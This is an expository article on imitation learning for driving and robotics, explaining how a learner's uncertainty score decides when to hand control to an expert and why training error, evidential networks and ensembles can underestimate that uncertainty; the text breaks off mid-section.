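# How well an imitation learner can estimate its own uncertainty

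## Imitation learning and handing control to an expert

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the *learner*, learns a task by copying an *expert* who can already do it. In robotics and self-driving research, the expert is usually a person steering a car or guiding a robot arm by remote control, though it can also be another controller that works well but takes too many resources to run all the time. The learner's *policy* is the function that maps its observations to actions. Nobody has to write down what good driving consists of, because the learner can learn from recordings of it.

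Imitation learners copy experts imperfectly, so many systems keep the expert available to take over. The learner acts alone while its estimate of its own uncertainty stays low, and hands control to the expert when the estimate rises. This depends on the estimate being accurate, because if it is low when the learner is wrong, the learner keeps driving the car and the expert doesn't step in.

### Behavioural cloning

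Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, is supervised learning, in which a training procedure fits a function to inputs paired with correct outputs. One of its first applications was keeping a car in its lane. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trace this application to Pomerleau's ALVINN of the late 1980s, a small neural network that took in a camera image and a range-finder reading and returned a steering angle.

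The expert drives, and at each moment the car records an observation $o_n$ (the camera image) and the expert's action $a_n$ (the steering angle). Given $N$ such pairs, the training procedure looks for the policy $\pi$ that makes the mean squared error as small as possible:

$$L(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \left\| \pi(o_n) - a_n \right\|^2$$

If the expert steered 2 degrees left and the learner would have steered 3, the pair adds 1 to the sum. A 10-degree difference adds 100. The *training error* is the value of $L$ on the demonstrations used for training, and the *held-out error* is its value on demonstrations kept out of training. Both measure how closely the learner's steering matches the expert's in the positions the expert reached while driving, and neither includes a penalty for leaving the road.

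### Small errors that grow

A driving policy's actions affect what it sees next, whereas a photo classifier's mistakes don't change which picture comes next. Suppose the learner steers half a degree too far right on a straight road. A few seconds later the car is closer to the edge line than the expert ever drove, the camera shows a view that no demonstration contains, and the policy's output is a guess. A bad guess takes the car even further out. This difference between the situations seen in training and those met in use is called *distribution shift*, and the resulting buildup of mistakes is called compounding error.

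Good experts make the problem worse. Zhang and Cho define the set of states that each policy can reach, and observe that the expert's set is smaller than that of any other reasonable driver because the expert avoids positions that tend to end in a crash. The training data lie inside that small set, so they contain hardly any examples of recovering from dangerous positions.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a number on the damage. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the learner picks a different action from the expert, measured in states from the expert's own driving. Let the task last $T$ steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step, and let $J$ be the total expected cost. Then

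$$J(\pi_{\text{learner}}) \le J(\pi_{\text{expert}}) + T^2\varepsilon$$

Until its first mistake, the learner is still in the expert's states, so the chance of making that mistake somewhere in $T$ steps is at most $T\varepsilon$. After that, it may keep making mistakes for the rest of the run, up to $T$ in total. Multiplying the two gives a bound of $T^2\varepsilon$ expected mistakes per run. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, the bound is ten mistakes, whereas treating the steps as independent would give an estimate of 0.1.

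This bound is a worst case, but *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points to problems in which the extra cost does grow with the square of the task length. The paper also describes a test in which a simple controller learned to steer a kart in a video game from a human player's laps. The track floated in space, so the kart could fall off at any point. More laps from the human did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and none showed how to recover.

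The remedy in the same work is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. DAgger first trains a policy by ordinary cloning. Then the learner drives, the expert labels each state the learner reached with the correct action, and DAgger adds these pairs to the dataset and trains a new policy on all of it. The cycle repeats. In the lane example, when the car drifts towards the edge line, the expert labels that view "steer back left", which is the example the original demonstrations lacked. On the kart track, DAgger collected about 1,000 data points per round, and after 15 rounds the kart no longer fell off.

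DAgger's guarantee replaces $T^2\varepsilon$ with roughly $uT\varepsilon_N$. Here $\varepsilon_N$ is the error of the best available policy on the states the learners visited during training, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the cost grows only linearly in $T$. If recovery may be impossible, as on a cliff road, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is again quadratic in $T$. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that the improved bounds also depend on some policy being able to reach a low error on the visited states.

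Later theory improves on the classic result for some problems with discrete actions, such as choosing the next word or chess move, but finds faster error growth for some with continuous actions, such as steering angles. According to the summary in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026), cloning a deterministic expert with a logarithmic loss instead of a count of mistakes reduces the error's growth with task length to linear, provided that the set of candidate policies is finite and contains the expert's. For continuous actions, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs control problems in which any smooth, deterministic learner that sees only expert data has an execution error that exceeds its error on the expert's states by a factor exponential in the task length. This happens even though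 the systems are stable, meaning that a disturbance left alone dies away.

A learner can avoid the exponential error in their construction by committing to several actions at a time, or by choosing at random in a way that depends strongly on the state, as diffusion policies can (these generate an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point). Expert data that cover a wide enough range of situations also help, and there is some experimental support for this. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, trained policies on a simulated furniture-assembly task and found clear signs of compounding error with 100 demonstrations, but only a modest influence with 200 or more. The exponential result therefore shows that a learner with low error on expert data can still do badly when it acts on its own, but it doesn't reliably predict how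 any particular robot will perform.

### The gate

Plain DAgger lets an unfinished learner drive, which is acceptable in a kart game and much less so on a road. It is also hard on human experts. In its purest form the human's steering never reaches the wheels, and Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argue that people who get no response from a vehicle, or a delayed one, give worse labels. Both problems call for a rule that decides at each moment who acts. That rule is the *gate*:

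$$a(s) = \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{learner}}(s) & \text{if } u(s) \le \tau \\ \pi_{\text{expert}}(s) & \text{if } u(s) > \tau \end{cases}$$

From here on, $u(s)$ is the uncertainty score in state $s$, and $\tau$ is the *threshold*. The score can come from a second network that predicts the learner's error, as in Zhang and Cho's SafeDAgger, or from the spread among several networks. *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) proposed a gate that uses this spread as one of its two conditions. A gate meant to save the expert work has to compute $u(s)$ without querying the expert.

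A higher uncertainty threshold saves the expert's time but increases risk. The expert drives almost constantly when the threshold is near zero and almost never when it is high. Most designers pick a value by hand. Kelly and colleagues instead recorded the uncertainty score each time a human driver chose to take over, then set the threshold to the average of the last quarter of those scores, reasoning that the learner was by then close to its final version.

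The method of Kelly and colleagues is *human-gated*, meaning that a person watches and takes control when the car leaves what the person regards as safe territory. The person needs no uncertainty score to decide, but must watch constantly, and Kelly and colleagues rule the method out for domains where a human cannot spot danger and react quickly. In a *robot-gated* system, the machine computes $u(s)$ and calls the expert itself. The expert can do something else in the meantime, but there may be nobody watching when the score is wrong.

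Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, show in a driving simulator that the variance of a learner's actions can be low when the learner needs help and high when it doesn't. In one run, the car ahead turned sharply right. The human supervisor judged that someone should step in, but the variance stayed under the threshold, and a safety violation followed. In another run, a more practised learner was handling a curve correctly, but the variance rose above the threshold. Both are hand-picked examples from a paper that proposes a rival method, so they don't show how often such errors happen.

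### Not knowing and not being able to know

Uncertainty about the right steering angle can come from two sources, and Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, give the standard account of them. *Epistemic* uncertainty is ignorance that enough data would remove. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from noise in the observations, so more data of the same kind would not reduce it.

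For the lane-keeping car, a snow-covered road is an epistemic case if every demonstration took place on dry asphalt. The right action exists and the expert knows it, but the learner has never seen an example. A traffic island that the expert passes on the left half the time and on the right the other half is an aleatoric case. However many passes the car records, the image alone will not settle which side comes next. (A learner that minimises squared error does something worse than hesitate here: the average of left and right is straight ahead, into the island.)

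A gate that decides when to call the expert needs an estimate of epistemic uncertainty above all, because the expert adds new information in unfamiliar situations. Kendall and Gal warn that a model of aleatoric uncertainty alone cannot identify inputs unlike the training data. For example, a self-driving car could learn exactly how much steering varies on dry roads and still not report higher uncertainty in snow.

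The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the definitions suggest. A sensor that reads the expert's indicator lights would make the choice at the traffic island predictable, and *JUCAL* (2026) makes the general point that extra measurements can reduce supposedly irreducible uncertainty. The phrase "enough data" also doesn't specify which data. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that some epistemic uncertainty remains after any amount of data from the usual source, although a single observation from another source would remove it. Young's example is abstract, but the point applies to driving, where a car may learn nothing about snow from another million kilometres on dry asphalt. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and argues that researchers use the two terms for more concepts than two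 terms can cover. The terms remain useful for gates if "more data" means more *relevant* data.

### Measuring how good a gate is

A *missed query* occurs when the learner is about to fail and the gate does not call the expert. A *false alarm* occurs when the gate calls the expert although the learner would have succeeded. Missed queries usually end in a visible failure. False alarms are hard to count on a real road because, once the expert takes the wheel, nobody can see what the learner would have done. A simulator can rerun the scene with the learner in control.

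The *true positive rate* is the share of failure cases in which the gate calls the expert, so a gate with a rate of 0.9 misses one failure in ten. The *false positive rate* is the share of success cases in which it calls the expert. Both rates change with the threshold, so it is hard to compare two scores fairly at any single threshold. Researchers therefore often report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher score than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

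A score meant as a probability of failure is *calibrated* if it matches how often the learner actually fails, so that the learner fails in about 10% of the cases scored 10%. The invented numbers below, for 400 short drives, show how far ranking and calibration can diverge.

| Road | Score: stated chance of failure | Drives | Failures | Actual failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, straight | 1% | 100 | 2 | 2% |
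| Gentle bend | 2% | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Worn lane markings | 4% | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Snow | 8% | 100 | 90 | 90% |

The score ranks every row correctly by risk, and its AUROC is 0.90, which most people would call good. But it is too low in every row and understates the risk about tenfold on average. An engineer who takes the score at face value and wants to call the expert whenever the chance of failure exceeds 10% will set $\tau = 0.10$. The gate then never calls the expert, so all 152 failures are missed queries. With $\tau = 0.03$, the same score catches 140 of them but raises 60 false alarms among the 248 drives that would have gone well.

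The AUROC doesn't detect this, since dividing every score by ten would leave it unchanged. A score can also have the opposite fault. If it is 38% on every drive, it matches the overall failure rate almost exactly but doesn't distinguish snow from dry asphalt. Many scores, such as the variance among several networks, are not probabilities, so "too low" only means too low for the threshold in use. An engineer can often fix a score that ranks well by rescaling it or moving the threshold, but this requires a record of how often the learner fails on each kind of road, which demonstrations by an expert who never leaves the lane don't provide.

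## Why low training error does not show that a policy is certain

The training error is the easiest candidate for the uncertainty score $u(s)$ to obtain, because every training run already produces it. But a policy can reproduce its demonstrations almost exactly without having learned what to do. Linear regression shows why, and it is simple enough to work out in full.

### Training error can fall while real error rises

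Suppose a car records $n$ moments of expert driving. Each record holds $p$ measurements of the scene, such as the bend of the road and the distance to the edge line. The expert's steering angle is a weighted sum of these measurements plus random jitter with variance $v$. Linear regression picks the $p$ weights that give the lowest mean squared error on the records. The expert then drives through the same $n$ scenes again with new jitter, which gives new labels for the same inputs.

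The fitted angles are $\hat{y} = Hy$, where $y$ lists the recorded angles and the matrix $H$ depends only on the measurements. In least squares $H^\top H = H$, and the diagonal entries of $H$ add up to $p$. Luan, Lee and Zhu (2021), in *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression*, give general formulas for the two expected errors, which these facts reduce to

$$\text{training error} = v + \frac{v}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}(H^\top H - 2H) = v\left(1 - \frac{p}{n}\right)$$

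$$\text{error on fresh labels} = v + \frac{v}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}(H^\top H) = v\left(1 + \frac{p}{n}\right)$$

Each extra weight lets the model fit a little more of the jitter in the records, which lowers the training error by $v/n$. It also raises the error on the second drive by the same amount, because the jitter on that drive is different.

The table uses $v = 1$ and $n = 100$. The expert's steering depends on only ten of the measurements. The last column gives the expected error on entirely new scenes, which is $v\left(1 + \frac{p}{n-p-1}\right)$ assuming the measurements are normally distributed.

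| Measurements $p$ | Training error | Same scenes, fresh labels | New scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 90 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 11.0 |

An engineer who used training error as the uncertainty score would trust the last of these policies most.

The gap of $2vp/n$ between the first two columns is called the *optimism* of the training error. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, restate a theorem of the statistician Bradley Efron that extends it to any fitting procedure, neural networks included:

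$$\text{optimism} = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{Cov}(y_i, \hat{y}_i)$$

The covariance measures how strongly each recorded label affects the policy's output at the same input. A policy flexible enough to reproduce every label has zero training error but an error of $2v$ on fresh labels.

This argument has two limits. First, it applies only when the expert's actions have jitter. If the expert is a controller that always gives the same output for the same input, $v$ is zero and so is the optimism. Second, a training error of zero doesn't prove that a policy is bad. Patil and colleagues fitted models with up to 300 features to 100 examples, and the model that predicted best was among those that fitted the training data perfectly. Some of the worst models also fitted it perfectly, so training error can't be used to tell them apart from the best one.

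Held-out error avoids the optimism, since the jitter in held-out demonstrations played no part in the fit. It doesn't avoid the next problem.

### Two policies that fit the same demonstrations

Let $x$ be the car's distance in metres to the right of the lane centre, and suppose the expert demonstrated steering at five positions: $x = -0.2, -0.1, 0, 0.1$ and $0.2$. There is no jitter. Policy A steers back towards the centre in proportion to the distance, with negative angles meaning left:

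$$A(x) = -10x \text{ degrees}$$

Policy B adds a term that is zero at each of the five positions and nowhere else:

$$B(x) = -10x + 20\,(x+0.2)(x+0.1)\,x\,(x-0.1)(x-0.2)$$

Both policies have a training error of exactly zero, but they differ at every position that was not demonstrated. Between the demonstrated positions they differ by less than a thousandth of a degree, so held-out demonstrations from the same careful expert would hardly distinguish them either. But one metre to the right of centre, policy A steers 10 degrees left, back into the lane, while policy B steers 9 degrees right, off the road.

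Choosing A because it is simpler, as most people would, means assuming something about the expert that the data don't contain. Neural network training often favours smooth functions, which builds in the same assumption. A real expert might steer gently near the centre and very hard near a kerb, and then the smooth policy would be wrong. A low error on expert data therefore supports a policy only in the region where the expert drove, and compounding error takes the learner out of that region.

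### Training a network to report its own uncertainty

A designer can give the network an extra output for uncertainty and train it with the other outputs, rather than infer uncertainty from the training error. This approach is called *evidential deep learning*. At the traffic island, an ordinary classifier outputs one number $\theta$, the probability that the expert passes on the left. An evidential network outputs a distribution $Q$ over possible values of $\theta$. A narrow $Q$ around 0.5 means the expert goes left half the time, while a wide $Q$ means the network has too little information to estimate $\theta$.

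Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) proved that a common way of training such networks makes zero uncertainty the best answer. The training loss for $Q$ is the ordinary loss $L_1$ averaged over the values of $\theta$ that $Q$ considers possible. For a convex loss, which includes the squared and logarithmic losses, Jensen's inequality gives

$$L_1(\bar{\theta}, y) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim Q}\, L_1(\theta, y)$$

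where $\bar{\theta}$ is the mean of $Q$ and $y$ is what the expert did. The right side is the loss for reporting $Q$. The left side is the loss for putting all the probability on the single value $\bar{\theta}$. So for every report of uncertainty there is a report of complete certainty that scores at least as well. With squared loss the difference is easy to see:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim Q}(\theta - y)^2 = (\bar{\theta} - y)^2 + \mathrm{Var}_Q(\theta)$$

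The variance that the network reports is added to its loss as a penalty.

Bengs and colleagues illustrate this with a coin, which has no inputs, and let $\theta$ be the chance of heads. After $N_1$ heads in $N$ tosses, the loss is lowest when $Q$ puts all its probability on $N_1/N$, however small $N$ is. If a single toss lands heads, a $Q$ that puts all its probability on the coin always landing heads has a loss of 0. A sensible reasoner who started with every value of $\theta$ equally likely and applied Bayes' rule would still consider a fair coin quite possible, but the resulting $Q$ has a loss of 1/6.

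The difficulty is that the training data contain no labels for how uncertain the network should be. A network can learn $\theta$ from tosses because each toss is a sample from the distribution that $\theta$ describes. To learn $Q$ the same way, it would need samples of $\theta$, but the coin has only one $\theta$ and nobody observes it.

Most evidential methods add a second term to the loss, with weight $\lambda$, that rewards a spread-out $Q$. In Bayesian terms, this pulls $Q$ towards a prior in which every $\theta$ is equally likely. Bengs and colleagues require only that expected uncertainty shrink as tosses accumulate and that $Q$ converge to the true $\theta$ in the limit. They prove that a small enough $\lambda$ violates the first requirement, because $Q$ is a single point from the start and has no uncertainty left to lose, and that a large enough $\lambda$ violates the second. They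 do not show whether any value in between satisfies both.

In their simulation, the reported uncertainty depended mostly on $\lambda$, which the engineer chose. They measured the spread of the best $Q$ by its entropy, on a scale from 0 for complete certainty to 9.97 for complete ignorance. With $\lambda = 0.00001$, the entropy was 0 after 10 tosses of a fair coin. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it was 7.4 after 10 tosses and 1.6 after 100,000, falling as it should. With $\lambda = 10$, it was still 4.9 after 100,000 tosses, although by then the estimated chance of heads was accurate to within a fraction of a percentage point. A coin with a 5% chance of heads gave similar figures.

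### What evidential scores are still good for

These proofs cover the losses that researchers had proposed by 2022. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2023) extended the finding and concluded that no loss seems to reward honest reports of epistemic uncertainty the way standard losses reward honest probabilities. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) concluded that these methods do not represent it faithfully, whether they predict categories, counts or continuous quantities. The last case matters here because steering angles are continuous.

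The defence of evidential learning is that it often works anyway. Jürgens and colleagues acknowledge its reported success at tasks such as spotting unfamiliar inputs, but point out that these tasks only require ranking inputs by uncertainty. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), a paper on search results, treats the method as a heuristic and relies on a reward for spread and on stopping training early to keep the distribution from collapsing to a point. Evidential scores can therefore be used for ranking, but the theory rules out reading them as literal amounts of uncertainty.

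The ranking is not guaranteed either. In *Decoupling Is Not Identification*, Wang (2026) trained small networks to predict the next character in *Moby-Dick* and counted exactly how often each eight-character string occurred in training. A standard evidential score had almost no correlation with that count (0.001) once Wang accounted for how confident the prediction was. The score was also barely better than chance at detecting strings that were missing from the training text (AUROC 0.51). When Wang trained the score on the counts directly, the AUROC rose to 0.77.

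Even this improved score predicted mistakes poorly, and much worse than the plain entropy of the prediction did. About 56% of the errors were on strings the network had seen in training, often because several next characters were plausible. The test used only one novel and a small network, but a robot's policy can likewise fail in familiar scenes as well as strange ones. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) reports another weakness, which is that the training signal vanishes for examples to which the network assigns zero evidence, so it can't learn from the examples that would help it most.

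### Predicting error from held-out data

Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, propose measuring the mistakes instead. DEUP, short for Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction, trains a second model to predict how large the first model's error will be at a given input. It then subtracts the part of the error that no predictor could avoid:

$$u(x) = \underbrace{e(x)}_{\text{predicted error}} - \underbrace{a(x)}_{\text{noise}}$$

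With squared loss, the expected error at $x$ is the variance of the expert's actions there plus the squared distance between the learner's output and the expert's average action. Subtracting the variance leaves the squared distance, which is the quantity a gate needs. Unlike the spread of an evidential network or an ensemble, this distance includes errors that arise because no policy of the chosen type can match the expert.

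The second model has to learn from held-out errors. Lahlou and colleagues warn that using training errors instead generally leads to underestimates. In the regression with 50 measurements, for example, the training errors average 0.5 and the noise is 1, so the estimated uncertainty would average −0.5. The correct average is +0.5, even at the old scenes.

The designer can estimate the noise $a(x)$ from the variance in responses to the same situation, either from several experts or from one expert on several occasions. Without such data, the designer can set $a(x)$ to zero and use the whole predicted error. This is cautious, but it would make the gate call the expert every time at the traffic island.

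A harder requirement in imitation learning is that the second model, which predicts the learner's errors, must see errors from the states where its predictions will be needed. It is a learned function too, so it can fit all the errors it has seen and still be wrong elsewhere. Held-out demonstrations from the middle of the lane contain no errors from the edge of the road. DAgger offers a way around this. If the system records the learner's error on each newly labelled state before adding that state to the training set, the new states serve as held-out data. Lahlou and colleagues also record errors before training on the new data when a learner gathers its own data.

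Once the learner is retrained on a state, its error there usually drops, and the old record of that error becomes out of date. DEUP therefore gives the second model extra inputs, such as the density of training data around $x$ and the variance of the main model's predictions. In tests without these inputs, $x$ alone was not enough for reliable estimates.

### Asking for two expert answers

*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) separates noise from ignorance by training a network on pairs of independent expert answers to the same input. Suppose a network predicts a 50% chance of heads. The coin may be fair, or the network may be unable to distinguish two kinds of coin, one with a 90% chance of heads and one with a 10% chance. Single tosses look the same in both cases, so telling them apart takes two tosses of the same coin. If the coin is fair, a first head leaves the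 chance of a second at 50%. If there are two kinds of coin, a first head makes the 90% kind more likely, which raises the chance of a second head to 82%.

The network learns to predict the second answer both with and without a view of the first. Johnson and colleagues call the use of the first answer cheating, since somebody who already knows the right probabilities gains nothing from it. Their uncertainty estimate for an answer $y$ is

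$$V(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x)\,\big[\,p(y \mid y, x) - p(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

where $p(y \mid y, x)$ is the predicted probability of a second answer $y$ after a first answer $y$. For the fair coin, $V = 0.5 \times (0.5 - 0.5) = 0$. For the two kinds of coin, $V = 0.5 \times (0.82 - 0.5) = 0.16$, which is $0.4^2$, the squared distance from 50% to either coin's true probability. The paper proves that this match holds in general if the pair predictions are calibrated. It follows that the gap between the predicted and the true probability exceeds $\sqrt{V/\beta}$ in at most a fraction $\beta$ of cases.

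One experiment tested the method on imitation in Frozen Lake, a small grid world. The experts take shortcuts across the ice and always avoid an unsafe patch, whose position changes between episodes. The learner sees the patch only half the time. When the patch is hidden, an ordinary imitator would still copy the shortcuts and sometimes cross the patch. In those cases, the pair-trained network rejected the paths across the lake and kept to routes that are always safe.

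The paired data can be hard to collect because both answers must come from the same situation, including conditions that the learner can't see. In Frozen Lake, the two demonstrations in each pair shared the same unsafe patch. Researchers can reset a scene exactly in a simulator, but not on a real road. Two people could label the same recorded video, though, as Kelly and colleagues argued, people tend to give worse labels when they get no response from the vehicle. The theorems also assume a discrete set of answers, so steering angles would need dividing into steps. Finally, calibration on the expert's states doesn't guarantee calibration in the states that the learner reaches after drifting off course.

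### When an ensemble agrees on the wrong action

Policies that all fit the demonstrations can still differ elsewhere. Ensemble methods use this to estimate uncertainty without extra labels. They train several policies, usually with the same design and data but different random initializations, and use the policies' disagreement at state $s$ as $u(s)$.

An identity published by Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby in the 1990s shows exactly how disagreement relates to error. Let $f_1, \dots, f_M$ be the members' outputs, $\bar{f}$ their mean and $y$ the expert's action. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) gives a short proof, which starts by splitting each member's error into two parts:

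$$f_k - y = (f_k - \bar{f}) + (\bar{f} - y)$$

Squaring both sides and averaging over the members gives

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_k (f_k - y)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_k (f_k - \bar{f})^2 + (\bar{f} - y)^2 + \frac{2(\bar{f} - y)}{M}\sum_k (f_k - \bar{f})$$

The deviations from a mean add up to zero, so the last term disappears. Rearranging the rest gives

$$\underbrace{(\bar{f} - y)^2}_{\text{squared error of the mean}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_k (f_k - y)^2}_{\text{average member error}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_k (f_k - \bar{f})^2}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

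*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) notes that later work extended the result to a wider family of losses, including the logarithmic loss.

Suppose five members output steering commands of 0.29, 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.31, on a scale from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right), and the expert would steer −0.20. The ensemble's mean is 0.30, so it is off by 0.50 and would turn right where the expert would turn left. The members' average squared error, 0.25004, is the sum of the squared error of the mean, 0.25, and their disagreement, 0.00004. That disagreement corresponds to a spread of about 0.006, so a gate with a threshold of 0.05 on the spread would leave the learner in control.

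If the expert had steered 0.30 instead, the error would be zero and the spread would still be 0.006. The expert's action $y$ doesn't appear in the disagreement term, as *Bias-Variance Decompositions for Margin Losses* (2022) also points out. A squared error can't be negative, so the average member error must be at least as large as the disagreement. If there is one right action and the members spread widely, some of them must be wrong, but low disagreement puts no upper limit on the error.

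Adding members doesn't solve this. *AgenticRS-EnsNAS* (2026) writes the expected squared error of an ensemble, apart from noise, as

$$\text{Bias}^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{M}\big[1 + (M-1)\rho\big]$$

where the bias is the error that the members have in common on average, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single member's output, and $\rho$ is the correlation between members. As $M$ grows, this approaches $\text{Bias}^2 + \rho\sigma^2$. The expected disagreement approaches $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$. It therefore contains none of the bias and only the part of the variance that the members don't share. With no bias, $\sigma = 0.2$ and $\rho = 0.9$, a very large ensemble would have a typical error of 0.19 and a typical spread of 0.06.

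Ensemble members make the same mistakes when their errors have a common cause. If no demonstration shows a closed lane, all five may follow the lane markings into the barrier. If the camera doesn't capture the expert's navigation display, no member can use what it shows. Lahlou and colleagues also identify causes in the training procedure, such as early stopping and the tendency of standard training methods to settle on certain kinds of function. These can give every network the same systematic error even when the architecture could represent the right policy.

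Better training can make the agreement stronger without making the policy right. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) applies the identity to two separately trained models. Suppose each has a mean squared error within $\varepsilon$ of the best that its type of model can achieve, and that the average of the two is also a model of that type. The average can't have a lower error than the best such model, so by the identity the mean squared difference between the two models is at most $4\varepsilon$. This bound doesn't depend on the best achievable error, so if that error is large, two well-trained models will agree closely and both be wrong.

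That bound applies to the kind of data on which the models were trained. In unfamiliar states, the models have no shared training data to constrain their outputs, so they may disagree, which is the best argument for using ensembles as gates. But they may still agree there, because five networks with the same design and training recipe are a small and rather uniform sample of all the policies that fit the demonstrations.

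Johnson and colleagues measured the shortfall on photographs that more than 50 people had each labelled, so the true distribution of answers was known fairly well. The average epistemic variance estimated by an ensemble of eight networks was 0.014, while the actual squared error was 0.053. When the researchers made the task harder by adding classes and scrambling the centre of each image, the ensemble's actual error rose to 0.148, but its estimated variance stayed at 0.014. On the harder task, the estimate from their better pair-trained network was 0.153, against an actual error of 0.150. The test images were of the same kind as the training images, so the ensemble's underestimate didn't depend on distribution shift.

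Researchers still disagree about how widely this conclusion applies. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) disputes a claim that current methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty are fundamentally incomplete because they miss bias, and argues that a model can be trusted locally where its spread is calibrated. This defence is reasonable, but somebody has to check the calibration against expert answers, since agreement among the ensemble members can't establish it.

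### Mistaking one's own actions for the expert's

All the errors so far could occur in a single decision, but a policy that takes its own past actions as input can also become more confident as it acts, without learning anything. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) explains this effect with an example of two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model trained on records of the expert correctly learns that the box the expert opens contains the prize.

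Now the model has to choose, and nobody reveals where the prize is. It gives each box a probability of one half and picks box 1 at random. If the model treats this choice as though the expert had made it, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{prize in 1} \mid \text{opened 1}) = \frac{1 \times \frac{1}{2}}{1 \times \frac{1}{2} + 0 \times \frac{1}{2}} = 1$$

The model now predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, although the real chance is still one half. It would have been just as certain after picking box 2. The expert's choice was evidence because it depended on where the prize was. The model chose at random, so the correct calculation treats its choice as an intervention and leaves the probability at one half.

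The same thing could happen on a motorway. Suppose the expert hears on the radio which of two exits is open, but the learner can't hear the radio. In every demonstration, the expert moved to the right lane only when the right exit was open. If the learner moves right by chance, its record of recent actions looks like that of an expert who heard that the right exit was open. The learner then predicts its next actions with near certainty, and $u(s)$ falls. An ensemble would not help if every member had the same record as input.

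Feedback from the world doesn't always correct the mistake. Ortega and colleagues simulated a row of five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the imitator plays machine 3 and gets nothing. That should cut the odds that machine 3 is the best, rather than machine 1, to a third of what they were. But an imitator that counts its own play as the expert's also multiplies those odds by $0.6/0.1 = 6$, so each failure doubles the odds in favour of the machine that failed.

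In one of three 20-round runs, the imitator played machine 3 in 19 rounds and collected 5 payouts, although machine 1 was the best. It also settled mostly on a wrong machine in another run, and found the right one in the third. In the other three runs, which used the correct calculation, it always settled mainly on machine 1. These six short runs illustrate the fault but don't show how often it occurs in practice.

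The remedy resembles DAgger. During training the learner acts, and an expert who knows the hidden facts then gives the action that would have been right. The training loss compares the learner's prediction with that answer, so the learner's own choices stop predicting the expert's. DAgger's usual advantage over plain cloning shrinks as the learner gets better at predicting the expert, but here the expert's answers remain necessary however large the model and the dataset are, because a recorded demonstration can't show what the expert would have done after a different action. Ortega and colleagues call learning the correct behaviour from recordings alone an open problem. They expect the effect to be negligible where the learner can observe most of what the expert knows, for example if a sign clearly marked the open exit.

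## What underestimated uncertainty does to safety, and what can be guaranteed

A single underestimate of the learner's uncertainty can be harmless, but a drive contains thousands of decisions, and the gate has to catch nearly every error among them to keep the drive safe.

### How missed queries add up

Suppose that the learner, acting alone, would err in a fraction $p$ of steps, and that the gate misses a fraction $m$ of those errors. Each step then has a chance $pm$ of an unguarded error, meaning one that the expert doesn't prevent. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one unguarded error in $T$ steps is

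$$1 - (1 - pm)^T$$

With $p = 1\%$ and $T = 1{,}000$, the learner would make about ten errors per drive without a gate. The table shows how a gate changes that number.

| Share of errors the gate misses | Chance of an unguarded error in the drive |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 5% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 1% |

A gate that catches 95% of errors would still miss at least one on about two drives in five. If one missed error in a hundred causes a crash, the car would crash on about one drive in 200, which is far too often.

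Real steps aren't independent, because the unfamiliarity that causes the learner to act wrongly can also make its uncertainty estimate wrong. Suppose the learner makes 100 drives of 1,000 steps each. On 99 of them the road is dry, and the learner makes 400 errors in total, of which the gate misses 5%. On the last drive, in snow, it makes 600 errors and the gate misses 60% of them, because the network that computes the uncertainty score wasn't trained on snow either.

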